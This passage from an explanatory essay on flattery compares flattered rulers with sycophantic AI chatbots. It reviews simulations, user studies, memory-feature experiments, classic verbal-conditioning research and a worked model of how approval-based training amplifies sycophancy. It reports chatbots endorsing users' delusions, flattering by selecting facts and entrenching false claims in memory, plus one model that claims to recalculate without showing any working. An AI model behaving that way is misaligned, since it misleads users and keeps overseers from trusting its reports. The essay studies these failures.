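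Invented facts are harmful even without flattery, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot did at every rate of invention. The difference comes from the feedback between the user's opinion and the flattering chatbot's replies.

The courtiers of a flattered king can produce the same result in an afternoon. If twelve of them each tell him what they know he believes, and he treats each as an independent witness who raises the odds by a factor of 1.5, his confidence will rise from 50 to 99 per cent even though they have only repeated his own opinion.

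### Flattering with true facts

To test whether it would help to stop the flatterer from lying, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that can report only true facts but chooses which of two to report. It supports the user unless both facts go against her. If she has just said that vaccines are dangerous, each fact has a 3/5 chance of going against her, so both do 36 per cent of the time and the chatbot can support her the other 64 per cent.

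| The user has just said | An impartial speaker supports her | A flatterer limited to true facts supports her |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are dangerous (false) | 40% of the time | 64% of the time |
| Vaccines are safe (true) | 60% of the time | 84% of the time |

A flatterer who selects true facts to suit a user's beliefs supports correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones. For a user who is exactly undecided, the two effects cancel out, and 60 per cent of the facts she hears point to the truth, just as they would from an impartial speaker. But if chance lowers her confidence in the truth below about 29 per cent, most of the facts the flatterer picks for her will point to the falsehood. An undecided user reaches that point after hearing three more facts for the falsehood than for the truth.

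By these numbers, if the conversation went on for ever, about 15 per cent of users would at some point become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood without having heard any untrue statement. In the simulations, which stopped after 100 rounds, the truthful flatterer likewise produced fewer spirals than a lying one but significantly more than an impartial speaker, even when it flattered in only a tenth of its replies.

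Courtiers who mention only the ruler's victories are like this chatbot. To judge how the war is going, the ruler would need to see every report from the front, or a few chosen at random. Random examples also helped people most in the number puzzle.

The model simplifies by assuming that the user hears only from the chatbot, that every fact is equally strong, and that the supply of facts never runs out. It also assumes that she always wants the truth, so it shows how flattery can ruin her judgement but doesn't cover how it might corrupt her aims.

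Records of real conversations contain feedback of roughly this kind. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses the chat logs of people who developed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29 per cent of their messages, and the users did so in 15 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. But nobody assigned these people to a chatbot at random, so something else, such as a worsening illness, could have shaped both sides of the conversation.

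### Warning the listener

Another remedy, which in principle could work very well, is to tell the user that the chatbot flatters. Suppose she knows that it always picks the true fact she would most like to hear. After she says that vaccines are dangerous, she would expect a supporting fact 84 per cent of the time if she is right and 64 per cent of the time if she is wrong. A supporting fact should therefore multiply her odds by only 84/64, or about 1.3, instead of 1.5. A fact against her should count for more than usual, dividing her odds by 36/16, or 2.25, because the chatbot offers one only when it has no supporting fact. With these weights the conversation moves her towards the truth on average, even while she is voicing the false opinion.

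A real warning tells a user that the chatbot may flatter her, but not how often or in which replies. Chandra and colleagues simulated an "informed" user who understands the chatbot's strategy perfectly but starts with no idea how often the chatbot uses it, and has to work that out while also learning about vaccines. If she underestimates how often, she gives the supporting facts too much weight, and some users happen to get a series of misleading replies before they correct their estimate.

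Spirals became much rarer among informed users, but they did not disappear. A chatbot that could invent facts still caused significantly more of them than an impartial one when it flattered in 10 to 50 per cent of its replies. Above that range the risk declined, because constant agreement is easy to notice. A chatbot limited to true facts did more harm to informed users than one that could lie, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result about courtrooms, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

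The remaining danger is small for any one person. If a reasoner has accurate beliefs about the speakers she might face, her 99 per cent confidence is warranted, and averaged over those speakers, she can reach that confidence in a falsehood at most about once in 99 conversations. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining effects as small increases, but they worry that a small increase across a billion users still affects many people. Caution also has a drawback, because an informed user who faces a constant flatterer correctly stops listening and ends up about as undecided as she began.

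Warnings seem to help real people less than they help the ideal reasoner. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him and carried on regardless. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective, but it did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict.

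One possible reason is that part of the harm comes from something other than false information. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling understood may matter more. The experiment cannot settle this, because the banner lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so most people may hardly have taken it in, and the results don't rule out that it had a small benefit on how much people felt in the right. A general warning also doesn't supply what the flatterer left out. Someone who has heard only reasons why she was right to shout at her sister still hasn't heard any reasons against it, however little she trusts the source.

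### When a flatterer's advice still helps

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found evidence that a flattering adviser is not worse than none. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

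The chatbot's tone was agreeable and complimentary in all 30 tasks, and on average 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 per cent expected it to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Instead, the conversation narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the gap of about one standard deviation seen without a chatbot. People also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on the tasks with a right answer.

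Flattery still did some harm. Conlon and Schwardmann told another version of the chatbot to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards, which raised the share of considerations supporting that choice to 77 per cent. Almost all of the benefit disappeared, and people's choices were about as far apart as with no chatbot. This version also tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, while making people more certain of their answers, much as Batista and Griffiths would predict. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices best, and the amount of flattering language predicted it worst. That agrees with the results of the number puzzle and with Rathje and colleagues' experiments, in which one-sided facts, rather than validation, made political attitudes more extreme.

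These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare flattery with different things. Chandra and colleagues compare a flatterer with an impartial speaker, and the largest effect in the number puzzle is the gap between the default chatbot and random examples. Conlon and Schwardmann compare a flatterer with no adviser. A flattering adviser can easily be worse than an honest one but better than none, and Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of the two chatbots shows that less flattery was better.

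The economic tasks and the vaccine model also differ in how much unwelcome information people receive. In the economic tasks, 38 per cent of what the ordinary chatbot raised went against the person's leaning. In the vaccine model every fact has the same force, so a 62 to 38 mixture taken at face value would push people further the way they were leaning. For the mixture to pull them back in the economic tasks, an opposing argument must have had more than one and a half times the effect of a supporting one.

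Conlon and Schwardmann give a good reason why agreeable advice might sway people less than disagreeable advice. Someone who leans towards investing her savings has probably already thought of the reasons to invest, so a reminder of them adds little, while a risk she had overlooked could change her mind. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people may discount agreeable language, as employers discount a glowing reference, and that a little flattery may make criticism easier to accept. In the number puzzle, by contrast, a sequence such as 8-10-12 gives someone who thinks the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" no hint of what she has missed.

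A spiral also needs many rounds in which the user's latest opinion shapes the next reply, and a three-minute chat about a tax bill leaves little time for one to start. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the helpful effect faded over the ten decisions each person made, but each decision was about something new. They acknowledge that flattery may do more harm on subjects tied to a person's identity or ego, which their tasks mostly avoided.

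A ruler can be worse off in each of these ways. He may discuss the same war with the same courtiers for years, and they may be his only source of news from the front. A chatbot that flatters someone about her savings still draws on general knowledge about investing, some of which she will not have considered. If the courtiers fear the ruler enough to hold back every bad report, he gets none of the unwelcome information that made the flattering chatbot useful. But if even a third of what they tell him is unwelcome, he may still be better off listening to them than deciding alone.

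## False information in an AI system's training, conversations and memory

AI systems receive undeserved approval too. A user may thank one for a program that doesn't run, or a person labelling training examples may mark a wrong answer as right. How long the mistake lasts depends on whether the approval changes the model's weights, the text of one conversation, or a note stored for use in later conversations.

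### Wrong answers that training treats as right

If most chronicles in a model's training text describe a king's defeats as victories, the model will tend to describe them that way to every user who asks.

A wrong label does similar damage when developers train a model to imitate answers that people marked as right. The model cannot reject the label during training, so the effects of false information and reinforcement are hard to separate. Correcting the label would prevent the harm, which suggests that false information is the cause, but part of the harm is that the approved behaviour becomes more frequent, which is reinforcement.

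In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this process in small language models that worked as shopping and customer-service assistants for simulated users. Every night, a program trained each model on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted as successes. One version of the judge, which saw the user's reaction but not the result, classified polite resignation as approval. Three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed after the first night of training. Across 97 two-week runs on the shopping tasks, models with a larger share of failed attempts in their training data tended to perform worse by the end (rank correlation −0.81).

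On the customer-service tasks, the judge interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted had failed. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they thanked the assistant for work it had got wrong.

A mistake in the weights lasts until further training changes it or the developers restore an older version of the model. Restoring is easy in Kongsilp's set-up because everything the model learns is stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can delete without changing the rest. The nightly training also rehearses only the 150 most recent examples, so the model gradually loses what it learned earlier, both correct and mistaken.

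Users cannot remove a mistake from a model's weights by starting a new chat. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 cases in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered a trivia question wrongly twice in a row. A new chat fixed none of them. Telling the model the right answer fixed 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the wording, but could not change its weights. These errors may not have come from anyone's approval, but a falsehood learned from bad labels would also survive a new chat because it too would be stored in the weights.

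### Praise within one conversation

A compliment in a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, but it becomes part of the context. If the user has called a faulty proof correct, the model may treat that as evidence and build on the error for as long as the compliment stays in the context. A new conversation starts without the compliment, unless the product has stored something from the earlier one. Within the same conversation, deleting the compliment and any replies it influenced removes the effect completely, because the model has no other record of it.

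In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) use this property to measure the effect of a single remark. They replay a conversation in which a model has answered a question, then ask for the answer again, once with an added line from the user and once without it.

### How models weigh agreement and criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured how much weight models give to agreement. In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that a second model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent, had picked the same answer or the opposite one, or they withheld the second model's answer. Gemma then chose again. The researchers had made up the second model, which let them set its accuracy and its answers.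 In half of the conditions, they also hid Gemma's first answer, so it had no record of its choice.

Suppose a model is 75 per cent sure of its answer, and the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. Agreement should multiply the model's odds by 7/3, and disagreement should divide them by 7/3:

after agreement, odds of 3 to 1 become 7 to 1, or 87.5 per cent

after disagreement, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 7, or 56 per cent

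Even an ideal reasoner's confidence would move further after disagreement than after agreement in this example, because disagreement is more surprising. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved by about 2.6 times the ideal amount after disagreement, compared with 1.1 times after agreement. Here, those averages would put its confidence at 89 per cent after agreement and 27 per cent after disagreement, so disagreement would make it switch answers.

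Gemma also became more confident when it could see its own first answer. With no advice either way, its confidence was almost exactly right when the researchers hid that answer and about 21 points too high when they showed it. When they attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma no longer stuck to it more than usual. A model can normally see what it said earlier in a chat, so it may become too sure of a mistake without anyone flattering it. The experiment could not establish whether agreement makes this worse, because Gemma's confidence was already close to the maximum when its answer was visible.

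In the traditional story, the flattered ruler listens to agreement and ignores criticism, but Gemma gave agreement roughly the right weight and criticism far too much. People may be closer to Gemma than the story suggests. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, they also seemed to give more weight to arguments against their leaning than to arguments for it. A model whose users never object would not benefit from its sensitivity to criticism, and would keep the excess confidence that comes from seeing its own answers.

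Newer language models vary widely in how they respond to criticism, so oversensitivity to it is not a fixed trait of language models. Huang and Zhang asked 11 newer models whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. When a user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini switched its answer 38 percentage points more often than without the remark. The same remark had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra abandoned its first answer in 2 of 24,000 replays across all the types of remark and answer format.

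In the same study, the researchers sometimes replayed a verdict that a model had given on a minority of its attempts. Eight of ten models were less likely to drop this verdict when a user endorsed it. False praise might similarly preserve a mistake that a model would otherwise correct, although the study's stories had no agreed right answer.

Tran tested how a user's agreement affected Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 200 trivia questions. When the user told the model that it was correct and asked it to answer again, it corrected 2 wrong answers and changed 8 right answers to wrong ones. When the user only asked again, it corrected none and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, the model corrected 12 answers but changed 71 right answers to wrong ones, which cut its accuracy from about 60 to 30 per cent. Agreement therefore left most errors in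 place, but unexplained criticism reduced accuracy much more.

These results concern agreement about answers, and none of the experiments involved repeatedly complimenting a model. Any that did would need a neutral comparison, because *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence can rise simply because the conversation has gone on longer.

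A model that never changes its answer is not necessarily reasoning well. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist users who merely disagree can make it worse at learning from users who supply new evidence.

Ideally, a model would discount praise from a known flatterer but still listen to a reliable critic. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) reports some encouraging evidence from Werewolf, a game in which players try to find hidden enemies among themselves. In a preliminary test, six leading models grew more suspicious of a player accused by a trusted source, and less suspicious when they distrusted the accuser. It is unknown whether they would discount compliments as readily.

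### Notes that outlast the conversation

Many products now carry information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT has had saved memories since February 2024, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Since April 2025, a background process called "dreaming" has also picked out details from past chats without the user asking. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that an upgrade in 2026 raised factual recall in OpenAI's own tests from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent. Microsoft (2025), in a notice updated in September 2026, scheduled the general release of chat-history memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot for mid-September.

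These features put notes into the context and not into the weights, so a note can outlast the model that was in use when the product saved it. C# Corner's *Perplexity Introduces Memory-Powered AI Assistants* reports that Perplexity's memory carries over when a user switches models, though users can delete individual memories or turn the feature off. Continual learning, in which a system improves through everyday use, is less established. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* presents it as a goal and says that companies throw away trillions of fragments of text from their systems' interactions.

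Mao, Zhao and colleagues (*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, 2026) tested what happens when a system stores something it should have questioned. They gave 16 models a first chat in which the user made a dubious claim, then a new chat whose questions did not mention the claim. In one case the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right, and the system saved this as the user's preference. When later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, it recommended cataloguing every item.

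Answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs when the system had saved it, compared with 35.6 per cent when it had not. Part of this gap may arise because a system that readily accepts a claim is also more likely to save it. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, a gap of 28.4 percentage points remained. The newest models in the study relied on the claim less often, in 40.8 per cent of runs when they had saved it and 16.8 per cent when they had not.

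Writing the note often made the claim look more reliable than it was. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact. In 25 per cent, it did not say that the claim came from the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) similarly found that models deferred to users' misconceptions more when they used memory systems than when they were given the earlier chats, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts the notes.

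Mao and colleagues studied users' claims about the world, not compliments to the AI system, but the same process could plausibly turn "I think your tax advice was right" into a note that the advice was right. A later conversation would then include the conclusion without the user's doubt or any sign that the user knew nothing about tax.

Retracting a claim in conversation does not reliably remove it. In one set of tests with the model MiniMax-M3, answers relied on the claim in 36.3 per cent of runs with no correction and 33.6 per cent after the user retracted it. Asking the system to correct or delete the saved note lowered the figure to 30.3 per cent, about the same as in runs that had saved nothing. Telling it to treat every note as unverified lowered the figure to 27.8 per cent.

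### Checks that a ruler may lack

An AI system can sometimes test its work without relying on anyone's opinion. If a user praises a faulty program, the system can run it and see it fail. Huang and Zhang found a simpler kind of self-checking with arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15 per cent of replies when nobody challenged its answer, and in 70 to 91 per cent after most kinds of polite challenge. Between 85 and 94 per cent of the replies with working reached the right answer.

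But a satisfied user gives the model no such reason to check, so developers would have to make checking routine and confirm that it happens. In one exchange, Claude Haiku 4.5 announced a careful recalculation, showed no calculations, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Developers can also get a second opinion from a copy of the model that has never seen the praise. But the copy shares the original's weights, so it will probably repeat any mistake learned in training, as the fresh chats did in Tran's experiment. A milder remedy is to show the model its own answer as if the user had written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that this reduced overconfidence. Agreement among several AI systems is not a safe substitute for evidence either. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong answers from other systems misled initially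 correct models more effectively than correct answers helped initially incorrect models.

Outside sources help if they contain the information the model lacks. In Tran's tests with four models, a retrieved sentence that included the answer repaired 67 to 76 per cent of persistent errors, while one without it repaired at most 12 per cent. Records of outcomes could likewise have shown Kongsilp's customer-service assistants which of the attempts they were thanked for had failed, but their customers had no access to those records.

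Some questions can't be checked in any of these ways. An AI system that advises a government on whether to start a war cannot test its advice by running a program, and the result may arrive years later or depend on many other decisions. If the officials who report that result also want to please whoever relies on the system, the system is in much the same position as the ruler.

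## Whether approval works on people as a reward or as a message

In the 1950s, psychologists began to test whether a listener can change what people say just by approving of it. Verplanck (1955), in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, had 17 students from his course on learning hold ordinary conversations about whatever came up with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. The students counted how many of the other person's statements began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe", and added nothing new to the discussion.

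With 17 of the 24 people, the student gave no approval for the first ten minutes, agreed with or paraphrased every opinion for the next ten, and disagreed or stayed silent for the last ten. With the other seven, the student agreed first, then stayed silent, then agreed again, to check that the changes were not just due to the passing of time. The table gives the median share of each person's statements that were opinions.

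| | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 people | 32% (no approval) | 56% (agreement or paraphrase) | 33% (disagreement or silence) |
| 7 people | 57% (agreement) | 30% (silence) | 60% (agreement) |

The share rose for all 24 people when approval began or resumed, and it fell for 21 of them when approval stopped. If approval had no effect, the share would rise for all 24 only about once in 17 million tries. People made about as many statements per minute throughout, so they weren't just becoming more talkative. None of them seemed to realise what was happening, although some got angry when the student began to disagree or stopped responding. Verplanck described the experiment to someone who later tried it on him, and it worked without Verplanck noticing.

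The main weakness is that the students did the counting themselves and knew what result to expect. Only one of them taped the conversation, so nobody could recheck the other counts. *Biasing Effects of Investigators* describes a small set of experiments in which recording errors favoured the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would explain. Verplanck doubted that such bias had affected his students' counts much, partly because some of them had been openly sceptical. *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements* (Hineline, 2013) describes a similar experiment that Centers ran in a laboratory waiting room in 1963. Approval again led people to offer opinions more often, and it also led them to offer more information, but it had no consistent effect on how often they asked questions.

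Even if Verplanck's counts are right, they show only that people gave opinions more often, not that they changed their opinions or repeated a mistake. They also don't show why. People may have enjoyed the agreement and done more of whatever produced it. Or they may have taken the agreement as a sign that a friend was interested in their opinions, and politely offered more. Paraphrase worked about as well as agreement, though less consistently, which suggests that people didn't need to hear that they were right. And when the student disagreed, some people started citing facts, as anyone might when challenged. That would reduce the share of "I think" statements even if approval were not a reward.

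### Whether people have to notice the pattern

The argument that followed was mostly about awareness, and it centred on an experiment by Greenspoon, also published in 1955. *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966) describes the experiment and the replies to it. Greenspoon asked people to say words in any order and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. They began to say more plural nouns, and the increase remained when he excluded those who had spotted the connection. Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by its consequences rather than by thoughts, concluded that approval strengthens a response automatically, much as food makes a rat press a lever more often.

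Dulany repeated the experiment in 1961 and questioned people afterwards. Nobody could state the rule about plural nouns, but 11 people thought the murmur rewarded them for staying in one category. This guess was wrong, but acting on it would still have produced plural nouns, because someone listing fruit will say "apples, pears, plums". Those 11 showed a strong effect. People who had formed no theory did no better than a comparison group that heard no murmurs.

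A year later, Dulany separately measured what people thought the murmur followed, what they thought they were supposed to say, and what they intended to say. The correlations with what they actually said were 0.36, 0.57 and 0.71. Squaring these correlations shows that beliefs about the murmur account for about 13 per cent of the differences between people in what they said, and intentions for about 50 per cent. On Dulany's account, approval gives people a clue about what the experimenter wants, and they then decide whether to go along with it.

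Others supported him. Levin found that a longer interview revealed awareness in people who had seemed unaware in a short one. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* reports an experiment that replaced the interview with an objective test of awareness, and again only people who were aware of the pattern improved.

But questioning people may create the awareness it is supposed to measure. Dixon points out that someone may work out the pattern only when an interviewer makes them think back over what they said. Dixon and Oakes therefore gave some people a complicated colour-naming task in the ten-second gaps between trials, to stop them from forming theories. Approval changed their answers as much as it did for people without the extra task, but their awareness no longer predicted the size of the change. Verplanck replied in *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants* that a stated hypothesis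 is itself verbal behaviour, which experimenters can study directly like any other.

Much later, Greenwald and De Houwer, in *Unconscious Conditioning*, found some support for each side. They repeatedly showed people a meaningless string of consonants just before a word from one of two categories. When people could see the strings clearly, they learned the connection only if they were aware of it. When the strings flashed by too fast for most people to see, some learning still occurred. The experiment did not involve approval, but a compliment is more like the visible strings, since people normally hear it. That favours Dulany, though people can hear a compliment without noticing which of their actions tend to earn it.

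The dispute over awareness doesn't settle whether flattery works by reinforcement, because a person can notice a pattern of approval and still act to get it, like the general who besieges cities for the cheering. Dulany's results count against automatic reinforcement, but not against reinforcement in general. Psychologists who follow B. F. Skinner define a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour, so agreement could count as one even if it worked as a message.

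The remedy does depend on whether the general is aware of the effect. If cheering only affects him when he notices it and decides to seek it, he can also decide to stop seeking it. If it affects him without his noticing, he would need someone else to point it out, or a court that cheered less.

### What people infer from "good"

Approval also tells people what the approver thinks. Insko and Cialdini developed this idea in two 1969 papers, one of which tested three interpretations of what happens when an interviewer approves of someone's opinions. In their two-factor account, when an interviewer says "good" after each answer in favour of a policy, the respondent learns that the interviewer favours it. The word also builds rapport, and people more readily adopt the views of someone they like.

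This account makes predictions that a simple reward theory does not. A disapproving grunt after every answer against the policy would convey the same information about the interviewer's opinion as "good" does, but it should change fewer minds because it would damage rapport. "Good" should also have less effect when it comes from someone the respondent dislikes. Verplanck wondered about this case but did not test it.

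Ostrom and Goldstein (1970), in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, tested whether people draw this inference from "good". Each of the 90 female students whose data they used met a friendly young man secretly working for the experimenters. She then read a questionnaire he had supposedly filled in, which the experimenters had faked to make him seem to agree with her about most things. A third of the students also read that he was strongly in favour of pay television, another third read that he was strongly against it, and the rest learned nothing about his view on it.

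The man then read out 12 statements about pay television, and the student agreed or disagreed with each. With some students he said "good" whenever the answer favoured pay television, and with others whenever the answer opposed it. Half of the statements were positive and half negative, so his approval depended on the student's position and not on whether she said "agree".

Afterwards, the students thought he was more favourable to pay television if he had approved of favourable answers than if he had approved of unfavourable ones. This was true even of students who had just read his own extreme opinion, so a few repetitions of one word partly offset what he had apparently written about himself. The result supports the first step in Insko and Cialdini's account, but people might infer his opinion without that inference changing their own.

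If approval is a message, it should also matter whether the speaker means it. Shapiro (1981), in *Does Sincerity Matter?*, tested this with 20 student assistants, who each gave two people a questionnaire about family life, encouraging authoritarian answers from one and democratic answers from the other. Assistants who held more democratic views had more influence when they encouraged democratic answers (a correlation of 0.47). The correlation for authoritarian answers was weaker and not statistically significant, and there was no firm evidence that encouragement worked at all. A second experiment, with 80 pairs of students discussing a political issue, found no effect of either encouragement or sincerity. Shapiro thought this was probably because the second task involved much less interaction. The evidence that insincere approval is weaker is therefore thin, and Fogg and Nass's computer users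 felt better after praise they knew was meaningless.

Another experiment gives better evidence that agreement can be a reward. *Performance changes in human conditioning as a function of shifts* treats agreement as a reward that can vary in size, like a portion of food for an animal. People responded faster when the agreement switched from topics that bored them to topics that interested them, and slower when it switched the other way. This is hard to explain as people adopting someone else's view, because the experiment measured how fast they responded, not what they believed. But they may just have been more curious about the interesting statements.

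These results suggest that approval may affect opinions mainly as a message, while as a reward it has more effect on how often or how eagerly people do something. Rathje and colleagues' chatbot experiments fit this pattern, since the facts rather than the validation changed people's attitudes. Enjoying the validation could still affect which chatbot people go back to, and so what information they get later.

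These studies give little sign that brief approval has lasting effects, whatever the mechanism. In Verplanck's conversations, the typical share of opinions returned to near its starting level within ten minutes after the approval stopped. Ostrom and Goldstein and Shapiro measured attitudes in the same session as the approval, so their experiments can't show whether a change would have lasted until the next day.

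*The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, which looks back at the "hm-hm" experiments from the point of view of psychotherapy, calls many of them somewhat naive because they treated approval as a reward without considering who gave it, to whom and in what setting. Hineline, a behaviourist, thinks critics of the conditioning experiments were inconsistent. Many psychologists insisted in the 1960s that people had to be aware of the pattern, but the field later accepted unconscious memory and attitudes without revisiting its objections to the experiments.

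### From students to rulers

The setting of these experiments differs in important ways from a ruler's court. Most people in them were students talking to other students, and the person giving approval had nothing to gain from them. In the experiments on attitudes, the approver also approved of only one side, so saying "good" could pull people towards it. A flatterer has no fixed position and approves of whatever the ruler already thinks. The message that he is right would tend to make the ruler surer of his opinion, not change it. Verplanck's students were closer to flatterers because they agreed with every opinion they heard.

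But praise for everything gives a ruler no reason to prefer his mistakes to better choices, and may lose its value with repetition. Verplanck noted that his conversations were too short to show whether people would tire of agreement.

Other features of a ruler's position could make approval more powerful than it was in the experiments. Verplanck suspected that approval might work better, and its effect wear off more slowly, when people talked about topics they felt deeply about, but few of his conversations touched on such topics. Seven of the people he studied left or fell silent before the last ten minutes were up, after their partner had begun to disagree or stopped responding. A ruler whose adviser does the same can dismiss the adviser and appoint someone more agreeable, so the approval need not stop for long.

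To show that reinforcement harms leaders, researchers would need a record of which decisions subordinates praised, how those decisions turned out, and whether the leaders knew the outcomes. They could then check whether leaders repeated praised mistakes more often than unpraised ones, even when they knew both had failed. Few studies of powerful people come close to this. Park and colleagues' survey of chief executives is better evidence about self-image than about reinforcement. Training on human approval, by design, makes an AI system produce approved outputs more often, but this does not establish that praise affects leaders the same way. Researchers have tested reinforcement in leaders less than they have tested false information or self-image.

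## How human approval reinforces mistakes in an AI system

In experiments on people, it is hard to tell whether approval works as a reward or as a message about what the person giving it thinks. Training a language model on approval mostly avoids this problem because the model normally doesn't see its scores, so it receives no compliment to believe or take pride in.

Suppose a user is wrong about something and a model can give either a pleasing answer, which wrongly agrees with him, or an unwelcome answer, which is right. Users approve of the pleasing answer 80 per cent of the time and the unwelcome one 60 per cent of the time. The model receives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the chance that the model gives the pleasing answer.

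Policy-gradient training is a common family of methods for making rewarded answers more likely. Here the training program has only one number to adjust, the logarithm of the odds of the pleasing answer. Approval of the pleasing answer raises this number in proportion to 1 − *p*, and approval of the right answer lowers it in proportion to *p*. An answer without approval leaves it unchanged. To find the average push towards the pleasing answer, multiply the chance of each answer by its chance of approval and by the size of the adjustment:

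*p* × 0.8 × (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × 0.6 × *p* = 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

The push is 0.05 when *p* is 50 per cent, 0.018 at 90 per cent and 0.002 at 99 per cent. It gets weaker but never reverses, so the model keeps moving towards always giving the wrong answer, even though users approve of the right one more often than not. If the steps are small, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes about eight times as long as going from 50 to 90.

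The push would be the same whether or not the model could state the right answer, and whether or not it had any self-model.

The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model stops this drift before it is complete. From a formula in the work of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, one can calculate where the model in this example would settle:

final odds of the pleasing answer = starting odds × e^(0.2β)

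A weaker penalty means a larger β. If β is 10, the odds rise about sevenfold. A model that started at 50 per cent ends at 88 per cent, while one that started at 1 per cent ends at only 7 per cent. A model that nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the user thinks, is therefore hard to corrupt in this way.

### Praise for everything and praise for mistakes

It might seem that a model that received praise for everything would become worse at everything. But suppose raters add the same bonus *c* to the reward for every answer. The extra push towards the pleasing answer is

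*p* × *c* × (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p* = 0

The bonus strengthens every answer equally, so on average it has no effect. In a short training run, it might still entrench whichever answer the model happened to give first. Programs can prevent this by subtracting the average reward before adjusting the weights.

Training on comparisons cancels the bonus too, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores:

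(*r*(A) + *c*) − (*r*(B) + *c*) = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

So a judge who likes everything a little more, but still prefers the same answers, teaches the model nothing different.

Real flatterers usually approve where they should have objected, rather than adding a bonus to an honest judgement. This narrows the gap in approval between good and bad answers. Suppose honest raters approve of the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a pleasing but wrong one 30 per cent. The table shows what happens when flatterers replace some of the honest raters.

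| Raters | Approval of the right answer | Approval of the pleasing wrong answer | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 90% | 30% | 0.6*p*(1 − *p*) towards the right answer |
| Half approve of everything | 95% | 65% | 0.3*p*(1 − *p*) towards the right answer |
| All approve of everything | 100% | 100% | None |
| Half approve only of the pleasing answer | 45% | 65% | 0.2*p*(1 − *p*) towards the wrong answer |

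Raters who approve of everything slow the correction of existing faults, and stop it if no honest raters remain, but they don't teach new faults. Raters who approve only of the pleasing answer reverse the correction once they make up more than three-eighths of all raters. A ruler who learned this way would keep his existing faults if his court cheered everything he did, but would become more warlike if it cheered only his wars.

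### What people approve of

The danger therefore depends on whether people give more approval to agreeable mistakes than to unwelcome corrections. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) investigated this using 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected people's choices.

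Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Agreement is also often correct, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues took this into account in 2026 when they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from different models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which contains the choices of people in five countries.

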